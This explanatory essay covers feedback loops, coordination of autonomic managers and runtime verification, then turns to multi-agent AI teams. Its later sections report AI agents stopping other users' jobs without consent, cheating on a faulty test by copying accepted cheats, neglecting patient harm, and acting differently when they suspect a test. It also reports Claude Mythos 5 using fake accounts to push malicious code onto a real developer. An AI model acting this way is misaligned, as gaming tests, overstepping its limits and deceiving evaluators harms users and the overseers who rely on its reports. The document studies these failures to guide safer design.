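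An agent that edits its own instructions or memory can carry a mistake into later tasks. If the shop's agent wrongly concludes that restarting the database fixed a slow page, and saves this as a rule, it will restart the database whenever pages are slow. Some restarts will coincide with a fall in traffic and seem to confirm the rule. *From Network Automation to Trustworthy Autonomous Networking in the LLM Era* (2026), which examines the use of language models to run computer networks, warns that a configuration update can improve one measure while breaking a constraint that the updating process did not account for. It recommends checking each update for regressions, meaning things that used to work and no longer do, and being able to reduce a system's autonomy safely.

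*KYA* (2026), a framework for governing AI agents, rules out automatic tuning of its risk scores. After a critical incident, it identifies which risk factors applied to the agent and proposes giving them more weight. A person must approve the change, because one false alarm could otherwise "silently" weaken the whole system. Approved changes can only make the rules stricter, which prevents gradual loosening, but repeated false alarms could still make the agent steadily less useful if the approver accepts the resulting changes.

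### Which remedies carry over

The stability calculation requires a gap with a size and a direction. The shop can be ten servers short or five over, but an agent asked to repair the checkout page has no comparable number. The count of failed tests is a poor substitute, because an agent can be one line from a solution while eight tests fail, and it can lower the count by deleting tests. Without a meaningful gap, nobody can calculate a safe gain or set the width of a dead band.

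*A Control-Theoretic Foundation for Agentic Systems* (2026) tries to extend the mathematics to agents that adjust their settings and also switch between ways of working. It assumes a function that measures how far the system is from its desired state. With fixed settings, this distance shrinks at a rate γ. If the settings change at speed ρ, and L measures how sensitive the system is to them, the rate falls to γ − Lρ. If γ is 0.5 and L is 2, for example, a speed of 0.1 lowers the rate to 0.3, and a speed of 0.25 lowers it to zero. An agent that adjusts itself faster must therefore switch less often, or the combination may become unstable. The principle is sensible for an agent that rewrites its notes while changing strategy, but the guarantee depends on a measure of distance that most of the agent's tasks lack.

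AdaptGuard needs no prepared model, but it needs some measure of performance to recognize instability. Automatic braking also needs a measure, though it can use harm instead of progress. The shop could stop an agent when failed orders rise, even if nobody can say how close the agent is to finishing. Software could also catch some oscillation by checking a file's versions for an edit that the agent keeps making and reversing.

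Limits on retries, spending and the number of actions carry over to AI agents most easily, because software can enforce them just by counting. They are weaker for agents, though, because an agent's actions vary far more in their effects than server rentals do. A limit of one deletion an hour could save most of the machines in a network, but it would still let an agent delete the shop's entire order database.

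## When several adaptive systems disturb one another

Companies often run several autonomic managers, and managers that settle when they work alone can become unstable together. Suppose the online shop is ten servers short. Its single manager, working from fresh readings, rents exactly ten and closes the gap in one round. The owners then install a second, identical manager as a backup and leave both running. The next time the shop is ten servers short, both managers rent ten, which leaves it with ten too many. Both then release ten, which leaves it ten short again. Each manager has a safe gain of 1, so an engineer who tested either one alone would find nothing wrong, but together they have a gain of 2 and never settle.

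### Two energy savers that waste energy

Managers with different jobs can also interfere with one another. Abdelzaher (2008), in *Energy Management and Adaptive Behavior*, gives the example of a web server with two policies. Dynamic voltage scaling saves energy by slowing the processor when it has little to do, and admission control turns requests away when responses take too long. On a quiet server, voltage scaling slows the processor, so responses take longer and admission control lets in fewer requests. The processor then has even less to do, so voltage scaling slows it again, and the server handles less and less traffic.

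Abdelzaher finds such loops by drawing an adaptation graph. An arrow from one quantity to another means a change in the first causes a change in the second. The arrow has a plus sign if both move in the same direction and a minus sign if they move in opposite directions. Multiplying the signs around a loop shows whether it counteracts a disturbance (minus) or amplifies it (plus).

| Policies in use | Links in the loop | Product |
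|---|---|---|
| Voltage scaling | Processor load raises speed (+); speed lowers load (−) | − |
| Admission control | Delay lowers admitted requests (−); requests raise load (+); load raises delay (+) | − |
| Both | Speed lowers delay (−); delay lowers admitted requests (−); requests raise load (+); load raises speed (+) | **+** |

The amplifying loop runs through both policies, so neither designer would have drawn it. A loop with a minus sign can also be unstable. The shop's two identical managers form such a loop and never settle.

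*Integrating Adaptive Components* (Heo, Henriksson and colleagues, 2007) demonstrates a conflict between two energy-saving policies on 17 real servers running a standard benchmark that imitates an online shop. One policy was voltage scaling, and the other switched off machines that the site didn't need. Each policy saved energy by itself, but the combination increased energy use.

Abdelzaher's graph of this pair suggests why. Voltage scaling slows the processors when pages load faster than they need to. The on/off policy treats the longer load times as a shortage of machines and switches another one on. With the work spread over more machines, each has time to spare, so voltage scaling slows them all again. The farm ends up with many slow machines instead of a few fast ones. Suppose a machine draws 100 watts at full speed and 70 at half speed, because much of the power is needed just to keep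 it on. Seven machines at full speed draw 700 watts, while 14 at half speed draw 980 to do the same work.

The remedy was a shared module that set both the number of machines and their speed for the web servers, the application servers and the databases. When pages were too slow, it identified the most overloaded of these three groups, and otherwise the most underloaded. It then selected the number and speed of machines that would use the least energy in total. This cut energy consumption by more than 50 per cent when the workload was not high, and kept delays acceptable.

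### Learning from a rival that is also learning

Managers that learn from experience don't escape the problem, because each one changes the conditions that the others learned from. IBM researchers studied this in 2000 with programs that set prices using Q-learning, a form of reinforcement learning. The program keeps an estimate, Q, of how much each action is worth in each situation, and corrects it after every result:

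`new Q(s, a) = Q(s, a) + α × [r + γ × max Q(s′, b) − Q(s, a)]`

Here s is the situation, such as the rival's price, and a is the program's own price. The profit is r, and s′ is the next situation, in which the program can choose any price b. γ sets how much future profit counts, and α sets the size of each correction. The expression in square brackets is the error in the old estimate. If only one program is learning, the rules of its world stay fixed, and it tries every action often enough while making ever smaller corrections, its estimates provably converge on the right values.

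The condition about fixed rules fails when a rival also learns. Suppose the online shop buys kettles for $10, and 100 customers a day buy from whichever of two shops is cheaper. The shop's program learns that charging $19 when its rival charges $20 earns $900 a day. Then the rival's program learns to respond to $19 with $18 on the same morning, so the estimate of $900, which was correct when the program learned it, is now wrong, and charging $19 earns nothing. For this reason, Sridharan and Tesauro (2000), in *Multi-Agent Q-Learning and Regression Trees for Automated Pricing Decisions*, warned that there is no theoretical guarantee of convergence when several agents adapt at once.

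Kephart and Tesauro (2000), in *Pseudo-Convergent Q-Learning by Competitive Pricebots*, found two outcomes in a model market with two identical pricing programs. In one, both programs arrived at the same policy, the estimates stopped changing and the error fell to zero. In the other, the programs arrived at different policies and never completely settled, leaving a small error. Ordinary Q-learning by a single program has no equivalent of this second outcome. An engineer who monitored only the size of the error might miss it and conclude that learning had nearly finished. The market had only two sellers and one product, so the result shows that such instability can happen but not how common it is.

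### A power manager and a performance manager

IBM's researchers later ran into the problem when they combined two of the company's products. *Coordinating multiple autonomic managers to achieve specified power-performance tradeoffs* (Kephart, Chan and colleagues, 2007) describes a performance manager that limited how many requests a server handled at once, and a power manager that slowed the server's processor to keep its electricity use under a cap. Processor speed and load kept swinging widely, even though the researchers held the number of customers and the cap constant and expected the system to settle.

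The performance manager calculated as if the processor always ran at 3,000 megahertz. If the processor were actually running at 2,000 megahertz, busy 90 per cent of the time and answering 36 requests a second, each request would take 50 million cycles, but the manager would calculate 75 million. As its estimates grew too high, it let in fewer requests. The server then used less power, so the power manager raised the processor's speed. The estimates came down, the performance manager let in more requests, and the pattern repeated.

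The swings stopped once the power manager shared the processor's actual speed. Kephart and colleagues thought it would generally be necessary to identify the smallest set of data that managers must share. They considered power and performance managers "practically guaranteed to work at cross purposes" without any such link.

They then gave the pair a joint utility function, the value of fast responses minus a penalty for each watt. The value was highest as long as responses took no more than a second on average. Without power management, the server drew an average of 104.9 watts. A handmade policy reduced this to 95.3 watts, and one learned by reinforcement learning reduced it to 96.1. With a larger penalty on power, a learned policy got down to 92.7 watts but missed the one-second target much more often. Much of the saving came from responding no faster than necessary. At one point the unmanaged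 server used 109 watts to respond in 0.35 seconds, while the handmade policy used 97 watts to respond in 0.9 seconds, and both response times had the same value under the utility function.

These results come from a single server with one class of customer, although the researchers expected the method to work for 14 servers. The hand-made policy took about a week of measurements, whereas the learned one needed 12 hours of data. The researchers thought that making a policy by hand would be too much work even for two servers. In a follow-up, Tesauro, Levine and Chan (2008) saved over 25 per cent of power by also switching servers off when demand was low.

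### What coordination costs

Engineers have four main ways to stop managers from interfering, and each has a price.

| Remedy | In the shop | Price |
|---|---|---|
| Central arbiter | One program decides how many servers run and how fast | Every product has to accept its decisions, and its mistakes affect everything |
| Different time scales | One manager adjusts processor speed every second, another changes the number of servers every ten minutes | The slower manager responds late to a sudden rush |
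| Shared objective | Both managers maximize the value of fast pages minus the cost of electricity | The owners have to price the trade-off, and the managers still need each other's readings |
| Negotiation | The managers exchange proposals before they act | Messages take time, and the managers may not reach agreement |

Unity's arbiter worked because IBM had designed the applications' managers to send it values on the same scale. Data centres usually buy their managers from different companies. Partly for that reason, Raghavendra, Ranganathan and colleagues judged a central controller impractical in *No "Power" Struggles* (2008). They coordinated the managers mainly by running them at different time scales.

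The system had five power controllers. The fastest adjusted a processor's speed at every time step, and the next enforced a server's power limit every five steps. Two more divided power among groups of servers, one every 25 steps and the other every 50. The slowest moved work between servers every 500 steps so that it could switch off the empty ones.

The slower controllers mostly gave the faster ones targets instead of competing with them. Normally, the controller that saves energy and the one that enforces the power limit would both set the processor's speed, and each could overwrite the other's setting. In the new design, only the energy saver set the speed, and the limit enforcer adjusted how busy the energy saver tried to keep the processor. To keep the processor busier, the energy saver slowed it down, which reduced its power use.

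Raghavendra and colleagues simulated 180 servers using records of real demand from nine companies. With coordinated controllers, the servers lost 3 per cent of their performance and exceeded power limits 5 per cent of the time, compared with 12 and 7 per cent with uncoordinated ones. These differences are fairly modest, partly because most of the servers were not very busy. In a test on one real server under sustained heavy load, with only the energy saver and the limit enforcer running and no coordination between them, the server overheated and went into thermal failover.

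There is less evidence for negotiation. Kephart and colleagues deliberately avoided it and left its possible benefits to future work. In *Component-Based Autonomic Managers for Coordination Control*, Gueye, de Palma and Rutten still described coordination as an unsolved problem and proposed controlling the managers with explicit logic that synchronizes their actions.

### Amazon's missing addresses

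A large recent failure began with programs that already shared an objective. On the night of 19 October 2025, customers lost their connection to DynamoDB in Amazon's Northern Virginia region. DynamoDB is a database service that many other Amazon services depend on. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* traces the failure to software that maintains DynamoDB's entries in DNS, the internet's address directory.

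One program, the Planner, regularly writes a new plan that lists which machines should receive traffic. Three copies of another program, the Enactor, put the latest plan into effect. Amazon runs them independently in separate locations so that the system keeps working if one fails. Before an Enactor applies a plan, it checks once that the plan is newer than the one in use. That night, one Enactor was unusually slow.

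| Step | Slow Enactor | Fast Enactor | Plan in use for DynamoDB's main address |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Checks that its plan is newer, then falls behind | | An earlier plan |
| 2 | Keeps retrying | Applies a much newer plan | The newest plan |
| 3 | Applies its old plan, relying on the check from step 1 | Starts to delete outdated plans | The old plan |
| 4 | | Deletes the old plan | None |

Deleting the plan removed every address for the service's main entry and left the system in an inconsistent state that prevented any Enactor from applying another plan. The two spare copies could not help because they depended on the same broken records, so engineers had to repair the entries themselves. They identified the cause within 50 minutes and restored the addresses after a little over two and a half hours.

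The outage continued for almost 12 hours after that because other automated systems were stuck in loops of their own. The software that tracks Amazon's physical servers had to renew its claim on each one, but there were so many that claims expired before it could finish. Every expired claim added to the queue, so the overload continued after its original cause was gone. Amazon had no established recovery procedure, so engineers limited the incoming work and restarted some of the tracking machines. Later, automatic health checks tested new servers whose network settings had not yet arrived. The results alternated between failure and success, so the checks repeatedly took working equipment out of service and put it back. That raised the load on the checking system, which then removed more capacity. Engineers broke the loop by switching off the automatic removal.

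The original fault occurred because one Enactor acted on old information. All the Enactors already had the same goal, to keep the addresses up to date, so neither a shared objective nor negotiation over goals would have prevented it. Repeating the check at the moment of each change would have helped, as would a rule against deleting a plan that is in use. Amazon switched off the Planner and Enactors worldwide until it could fix the fault and add protections. It also decided to limit how much capacity a single load balancer, which spreads traffic across servers, can remove when health checks fail.

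### AI agents with one budget

Teams of AI agents can fail in the same ways as simple controllers, because they also share resources and act on old information. They can fail in other ways that simple controllers can't, because they read each other's work and infer from it what is allowed and who is responsible for what. For each failure, it is useful to ask whether simple controllers would have had it too.

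In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) studied what happens when several people share a resource but each have their own agent. They built 77 scenarios in four settings and compared these teams of agents with a coordinator, a single agent that served everyone. In one setting, four to 16 researchers had overnight jobs that together needed more computing than their shared budget allowed. The table shows the value each arrangement achieved as a share of the best possible plan's value.

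| Model | Coordinator | Separate agents that could send messages | Separate agents that could not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 64% | 30% | 7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 32% | 12% | 2% |

The older theory predicts much of this. Each agent had its own user's jobs to finish, and nobody was responsible for the total. A lead agent, told to maximize value and rank jobs by it, acted as an arbiter and raised the results of teams of four and eight agents above the coordinator's, but didn't do so for the largest teams. Some of the behaviour was new, however. In Sonnet 5's teams, the share of agents that did anything fell from 66 per cent with four agents to 10 per cent with 16. Agents built on the GPT and Qwen models stopped or shrank other users' jobs without consent about four to seven times per run, while Opus 5 never did. Shared limits alone don't explain such large differences between models.

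In another setting, agents filled a shared food order or arranged a booking, and one user had a special request. The agent that completed the order had almost always been sent the request, but the message had reached its working text before it committed in only 47 to 67 per cent of cases. This closely resembles the fault at Amazon, and a similar safeguard helped. When the researchers reran failed cases with Opus 5, 45.5 per cent succeeded without any change. Blocking the checkout until the agent had read its messages raised this to 73.1 per cent, while letting only a lead agent check out gave 47.4 per cent.

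Communication can also make agents perform worse. In a simulated clinic where agents could already see a shared calendar and patient notes, Opus 5's teams booked urgent patients successfully in 81.0 per cent of cases without messages and 69.5 per cent with them. Better instructions, mainly to book a same-day visit instead of offering an alternative, raised the messaging team's success from 70.5 to 95.3 per cent, above the coordinator's 84.3. Much of the team's trouble therefore came from the agents' habits and was not an unavoidable result of using many agents.

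Agents with the same information can also all make the same choice, like the shop's two identical managers. *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) gave groups of nine agents one shared record. When each agent also received a different number, average completions in groups using OpenAI's Sol model rose from 6.00 to 7.25. When all nine received the same number, completions fell to 5.12. The different numbers gave the agents a reason to act differently, but they didn't help agents using Anthropic's Haiku, which chose the same option in every condition.

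### Problems that nobody owns

A team can also neglect a danger that one of its members, working alone, would have dealt with. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) had agents build a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. Treating a patient cost $4,000, discharging one cost $500, and missing a case was fatal. The agents had to catch at least 95 per cent of cases and keep the average cost under $1,000. These goals conflict. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so catching 95 per cent of cases means treating at least 27 people, which brings the average cost to at least $1,445.

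The researchers compared a single agent with a team of nine, in which a manager divided the work among eight programmers who could not message each other. With Claude Mythos Preview, the team's programs caught a smaller share of cases than the single agent's, by 59 percentage points. The gap was 36 points for Opus 4.7 and about one for Sonnet 4.6. In another task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five models, at three points. An owner therefore can't predict a team's behaviour from tests of one agent, or even from tests of the same team on a different task.

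Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility. Agents in teams were less likely to test the finished program, to notice that it would harm patients and to try to fix it. Across the models, a single agent's programs caught 24 percentage points more cases than a team's, but the difference shrank to about four points after the researchers controlled for these three behaviours. The evidence is weaker because the language model that labelled the behaviours had access to the outcome of each run, although it had to support every label with a quotation. The explanation also fitted the news task less well.

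Older engineering partly explains this failure, since a system built from eight sound modules isn't necessarily safe. But a controller responsible for one module would act only on that module whether or not there were other controllers. These agents would have fixed the problem if they had been working alone, but left it when it seemed to be someone else's job. Mutual review and group chat did not reliably help. The most dependable remedy was to have the manager write down the safety requirements for the whole system and make one programmer responsible for meeting them, with permission to change any file. All the models came from Anthropic, where two of the paper's four authors work, so it is unclear whether the remedy would work as well for other companies' models.

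### Cheating that spreads by example

Imitation plays the largest part in Vaid's experiments, which involved 20,111 agents. The agents worked on programming problems with one faulty test, which they could pass only by writing code that the instructions forbade. Most of the experiments used GPT-5.6 Luna. When its agents worked alone, 7 per cent cheated. Agents in teams could read a record of their teammates' earlier work. Once the record contained a cheat marked as accepted, 94 per cent cheated, compared with 4 per cent when it contained only honest work.

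A cheat in the record could spread because it shows other agents a method that works, or because its acceptance looks like permission. Vaid found evidence for both. Permission matters, because copying fell from 96 to 68 per cent when the same code carried an added line saying that an audit had reversed its acceptance. But when an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, 59 of the 172 agents that saw them still cheated. Cheating also rose from 4 in 68 to 30 in 68 among single agents with no cheat to copy when they were told that code that passed the visible tests would be accepted.

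Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the work of six neighbours. One planted agent cheated in every round, and nobody's work carried a label. The share of agents that cheated on the first problem rose from 11 per cent in the round after the first cheat to 30 per cent three rounds later. That share reached only 12 per cent when honest agents posted warnings about the faulty test. None of the agents cheated when they moved on to a second problem.

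Simple controllers could not have failed this way, because they don't take another controller's work as evidence of what the rules allow. AI agents don't inevitably fail this way either. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat. For other models, the timing of warnings mattered. After a warning, 20 per cent of agents copied an unlabelled cheat, but 82 per cent copied one that the record had already accepted. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments and used only programming problems, so the rates may be quite different in ordinary work.

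## Verifying a system that changes itself

Engineers who test a manager or an agent alone can miss faults that appear only when several work together. They can also miss faults in a single system that changes itself, because the version running a few months later may differ from the one they tested. The online shop's manager might pass every test in May, but by December it could be managing twice as many servers, with newer software and a different payment provider, a combination nobody has tested.

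Testing every combination of settings beforehand isn't feasible. If the shop has 20 settings that can each be on or off, there are 1,048,576 combinations, and testing each for one minute would take about two years. Some of the necessary information also doesn't exist beforehand, and the system can collect it only once it is in use. Weyns, in *An Introduction to Self-Adaptive Systems*, gives the example of a service that monitors patients' health and can change their medication or raise an alarm. How often it does each depends on how ill the patients are, and it relies on outside companies whose prices and failure rates vary.

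### A trial beside trusted components

In *The Vision of Autonomic Computing*, Kephart and Chess thought it would be "virtually impossible" to build test systems as large and complex as the real ones. They suggested testing a new component in its real surroundings, alongside more established and trusted components that do similar work. Its customers could also test it before agreeing to use it and while it was serving them, perhaps with a testing method the component supplied. Kephart and Chess reported no trials of these proposals.

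In the shop, a new manager could receive the same readings as the old one for a month, while only the old one's commands reached the servers. Engineers would see if the new manager tried to rent 50 servers at three in the morning. But they would not see how it responds to the results of its own decisions, because none would take effect. A manager that overcorrects would seem only slightly too responsive in such a trial, and would start swinging between too many and too few servers only when it took over. Letting it manage a tenth of the traffic would reveal more, at some risk to those customers.

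A testing method that comes with the component has a more obvious weakness, because the supplier can write a test that its own product passes.

### Before release, before each change and during operation

Later researchers divided the work of verification according to when each fact becomes available.

| Check | What it could establish in the shop | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Proof at design time | The manager never gets stuck between planning and executing, whatever readings it receives | Anything that depends on facts not yet known, such as how often a payment provider fails |
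| Check of each planned change | Fifteen servers should keep pages under two seconds | Errors in the model behind the calculation |
| Monitoring of behaviour | Pages are in fact arriving within two seconds | Harm that happens before the alarm |

Runtime verification means checking, while a system runs, that its behaviour or planned changes meet stated requirements. This includes everything in the table except the proof at design time. Some researchers use the term only for monitoring, in which software compares a record of the program's actions with formal rules about which actions may follow which.

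*Self-Adaptive Software Needs Quantitative Verification at Runtime* (Calinescu, Ghezzi and colleagues, 2012) reviews several other approaches that use formal methods. John Rushby argued that whenever software reconfigures itself, the new configuration should be certified as dependable. Other researchers defined a set of configurations in advance and had the software choose among them. This makes each configuration easier to examine, but the system can't respond to a situation that none of them suits.

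### Recalculating the risk while the system runs

Calinescu and colleagues build on a formula from two researchers in software requirements, Zave and Jackson:

`S, D ⊨ R`

Here S is the software's specification, D is a set of assumptions about the world in which it will run, and R is the requirements. The formula means that if the software follows S and the world matches D, then R must hold. Software can therefore fail its users because programmers implemented S wrongly, because the world no longer matches D, or because R never captured what the users wanted. Calinescu and colleagues propose a method for dealing with changes in D. Programmers still have to fix bugs, and owners still have to catch errors in R, such as typing 110 instead of 11.

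In quantitative verification at runtime, the system keeps a probabilistic model of itself and its surroundings. The model is often a Markov chain, a set of states with a probability for each move between them that depends only on the current state. As the system runs, it updates these probabilities from what it observes. A probabilistic model checker then calculates how likely each outcome is over all possible paths through the model, and uses the results to determine whether the requirements still hold. If they don't, the planning stage looks for a configuration that meets them.

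Calinescu and colleagues apply this to a medical service much like the one Weyns describes. In their model, 12 per cent of successful analyses of a patient's data call for an alarm. The analysis service fails 0.15 per cent of the time and the alarm service 4 per cent. One requirement is that no more than 0.5 per cent of analyses should lead to a failed alarm. The probability is

`(1 − 0.0015) × 0.12 × 0.04 = 0.0048`

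which is just within the limit. If the alarm service's failure rate rises to 5 per cent, the result is 0.0060 and the system has to find another provider.

The system can sometimes find such a problem before it affects the requirement. Patients can also set off the alarm by pressing a button. If several of those alarms fail, the system raises its estimate of the failure rate and predicts that too many analyses will lead to failed alarms, even if none has yet.

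Repeating the whole calculation after every observation would be slow for a large system. For some requirements, software can derive a formula like the one above before release and then only insert new numbers as they arrive. Another technique reuses results for the parts of the model that a change doesn't affect, and has cut checking time by a factor of up to 100.

Model checking a self-managing system still requires someone to supply a model of it. Calinescu's *General-Purpose Autonomic Computing* describes building the PRISM model checker into an autonomic policy engine. The design included modules that would learn a model from data, but the prototype did not yet include them, so an administrator had to provide one. Calinescu and Kwiatkowska (2009), in *Using Quantitative Analysis to Implement Autonomic IT Systems*, restricted their framework to systems whose components they could model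 as Markov chains.

### When retrying becomes too risky

Suppose the shop's checkout service sometimes crashes and the manager tries to repair it. Each attempt succeeds with probability 0.90, fails harmlessly with probability 0.08, and does damage, such as losing orders, with probability 0.02. After a harmless failure, the manager tries again. The owners require that no more than 2.5 per cent of crashes end in damage.

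Let d be the probability that an attempt does damage, h the probability that it fails harmlessly, and P the probability that a crash eventually ends in damage. Either the current attempt does damage, or it fails harmlessly and the manager is back where it started:

`P = d + h × P, so P = d / (1 − h)`

With these figures, P is 0.02/0.92, or about 0.022, so the manager may retry as often as it likes.

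Then the shop changes its payment software, and harmless failures rise to 0.30 while successes fall to 0.68. P becomes 0.02/0.70, about 0.029, which exceeds the limit. The chance of damage per attempt hasn't changed, so an engineer who monitored only that would miss the problem. The risk has grown because the manager now makes more attempts for each crash.

The manager can reduce the risk by capping the number of attempts, n, and passing any crash it hasn't repaired to a person:

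`P = d × (1 − hⁿ) / (1 − h)`

| Attempts allowed | Repaired | Damaged | Passed to a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unlimited | 97.1% | 2.9% | 0% |
| Three | 94.5% | 2.8% | 2.7% |
| Two | 88.4% | 2.6% | 9.0% |
| One | 68.0% | 2.0% | 30.0% |

Only a cap of one meets the limit, so the manager adopts it. Out of every 1,000 crashes, the lower cap leaves 300 for the staff to deal with, compared with 90 under a cap of two, and prevents six cases of damage. The owners might have accepted one case of damage per 1,000 crashes above their limit to avoid 210 extra calls, but their requirement gave the manager no information about that trade-off.

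### An argument that the system rewrites

Engineers in safety-critical industries such as nuclear energy, medical devices and air traffic control usually have to write an assurance case, a structured argument that their evidence is good enough to show a system is safe for a particular use in a particular environment. When a self-adaptive system reconfigures itself, its assurance case becomes out of date.

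*Engineering Trustworthy Self-Adaptive Software with Dynamic Assurance Cases* (Calinescu, Weyns and colleagues, 2017) presents ENTRUST, a method for keeping a system's assurance case current. Engineers write the argument before release but leave gaps for facts that only the running system can supply. After each reconfiguration, the software fills the gaps with the results of its latest checks and stores that version of the case. An auditor can later see why the system accepted a configuration. Where the rules require a person's approval for a major change, an operator can read the argument before approving it.

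One of the two test systems was an underwater vehicle with three sensors for measuring properties of the sea, such as its saltiness. It had to take at least 20 sufficiently accurate measurements every 10 metres, and its sensors could use no more than 120 joules over that distance. If it could not find a suitable combination of speed and sensors within two seconds of a change, it had to stop. Before release, the researchers used a model checker to prove that the controller could not get stuck and would always stop when this rule required it. The controller had to check at runtime whether the vehicle could take 20 measurements, because that depended on the condition of its sensors.

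The researchers simulated sensors that degraded and recovered. In three periods of the test, a vehicle that kept its original settings would have taken only 13, 15 and 7 measurements every 10 metres. The ENTRUST controller changed the sensors and the speed, and met the requirement each time. In further experiments with three to six sensors, it found an acceptable configuration whenever one existed and otherwise stopped the vehicle.

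The other test system traded currencies using six services, with two possible providers for each, which gives 64 combinations. The controller checked each combination in under 30 milliseconds and all of them in under two seconds. This system also had a two-second limit, after which it would stop placing orders. A seventh service would double the combinations to 128, and checking them at 30 milliseconds each would take almost four seconds. Checking every combination therefore suits only systems with few options, unless the check uses the faster methods.

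Calinescu and colleagues ran both systems only as prototypes with simulated failures. They also assumed that the vehicle worked correctly and that its requirements were right. The proof of the controller is less certain than it might seem because it applies to a model of the controller, and the evidence that the program running this model works correctly is a set of tests.

### What the guarantees assume

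A guarantee from quantitative verification depends on the accuracy of the probabilities it uses, and the most important ones are often the hardest to measure. If the shop's manager has made 200 repair attempts and four did damage, its best estimate of the damage rate is 2 per cent, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.5 to 5 per cent. The manager would need about 3,000 attempts to know the rate to within half a percentage point.

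Unfortunately, the result also depends far more on the damage rate than on the rate of harmless failures. With the original figures and unlimited retries, an error of half a percentage point in the damage rate changes P by about 0.54 percentage points, while the same error in the harmless-failure rate changes it by about 0.01. Filieri, Tamburrelli and Ghezzi add this kind of analysis to runtime checking in *Supporting self-adaptation via quantitative verification and sensitivity analysis at run time*. The analysis can identify which estimate needs more data, but the data has to come from elsewhere.

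The structure of the model can be wrong too. The retry calculation assumes that a repair has the same chances of success and damage on every attempt. But a harmless failure may indicate an unusual fault that the repair doesn't suit. If a second attempt did damage 10 per cent of the time, the probability of damage over two attempts would be 0.02 + 0.08 × 0.10 = 0.028, even if the original figures were right for the first attempt. The manager would have approved unlimited retries when it should have stopped after one attempt.

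The model also has to include everything the system might do. The currency system could choose among only 64 combinations, so the researchers could check them all. But a manager that can install new software has options that nobody has put in the model.

Finally, the requirement has to match what the owners want. A requirement that "no more than 2.5 per cent of crashes may end in damage" counts the loss of one order the same as the loss of the whole order database. The owners may therefore be unhappy with a system even if a model checker proves that it meets this requirement.

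### Checking an agent's actions and code

Nobody has such a model for the reasoning of an AI agent. Engineers can count how often an agent succeeds, but its next step depends on everything in its session so far, and it can write a new program when its existing tools don't help. A success rate measured on last month's tasks with last month's model may therefore be wrong for today's. Li and colleagues list translating written descriptions into formal models as one use of language models. This could reduce the work of applying formal methods to conventional systems, but if the translation is wrong, even a valid proof would apply to the wrong system.

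An agent's actions are easier to check because they have to pass through its tools. AgentSpec, Progent and Goujon's validation step all examine an action before it takes effect, without predicting what the agent will try next. The cap on retries likewise applies regardless of why the agent is retrying.

Engineers can also verify the code that an agent writes or uses. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with its partner Theorem in which Claude proved security properties in the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. Such formal proofs used to take experts years, which made them impractical for most software.

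The project started from the libraries' fuzz tests, which feed a program large numbers of varied inputs to try to make it crash. Fuzz tests can try only some of the possible inputs, whereas a proof covers them all. According to *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site OpenNET, software turned the fuzz tests into formal specifications, and Claude then wrote about 180 million lines of proof. Claude also found hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed and prepared fixes for them. A program called Rocq checks every step of the proof, so no one has to read it all or trust Claude. Rocq would reject a faulty proof whether Claude had made a mistake or tried to cheat.

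The proofs depend on the same kinds of assumption as the retry calculation. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that they apply to 239 specified starting points in the libraries and to inputs under 64 megabytes, in a model of a RISC-V processor and the Linux operating system. They show that a program will finish normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check. A library that meets these conditions can still return the wrong answer. EconoTimes and OpenNET both report that Claude also proved that one piece of software, the Linux kernel's compression code, follows its published standard.

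For systems that change themselves, the falling cost of proofs may matter more than the number of libraries. A proof about compiled code applies to one version, so every revision needs a new one. If an agent can produce that proof itself, the shop's owners could refuse any change to important software that lacks one. This would stop the agent from introducing certain kinds of bug, but it could still use reliable software to delete every order in the database.

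### Agents that suspect a test

Because of these gaps, developers still rely heavily on testing how an agent behaves. A test is informative only if the agent behaves the same way in real use. Developers can expect this of the shop's autonomic manager, because it applies the same calculation to simulated and real customers. But an AI agent may behave better when it suspects it is being tested.

An agent that always behaves well when it suspects a test could make test results weaker evidence than they appear. If engineers see no harmful action in 1,000 independent test runs, they can normally be 95 per cent confident that the true rate of harmful action is below about 0.3 per cent. But if the agent suspected a test in 900 of those runs, only the other 100 show how it behaves when it suspects nothing, and 100 runs without harm are consistent with a rate of up to about 3 per cent.

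That is the worst case, because a model can suspect a test and behave no differently. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, a post on the forum LessWrong, discusses Anthropic's attempt to measure whether such suspicion affects what a model does. Investigators examined the internal workings of Mythos 5.2 in records of automated tests, and a judging model scored whether awareness of being tested had influenced a substantive choice. The judging model found this influence in 43 per cent of the records, compared with 32 to 36 per cent for three earlier models. But cheema objects that Anthropic offers little or no estimate of whether the influence made the model behave better or worse, or by how much. Without that estimate, nobody can tell how far to correct the test results.

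An agent might also suspect a test when it is doing real work. Tests would then resemble real use more closely, but the suspicion could be dangerous. In July 2026, during an AISI cybersecurity test, Claude Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real software project. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) describes how the model used fake accounts to pressure the developer, who had nothing to do with the test.

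In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation in simulation. Mythos 5 often reasoned, with invalid justifications, that the people it was attacking were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. In at least some cases, therefore, its stated belief that nobody was real looks more like an excuse than an honest mistake. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that evaluators treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model has reasoned that it is in a simulation.

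Newer models behaved better than Mythos 5 in the recreated incident, but XenoSpectrum reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether this is due to better training or greater awareness of being tested. The test results are consistent with both explanations, but only better training would be a reason to expect the same improvement in real use.

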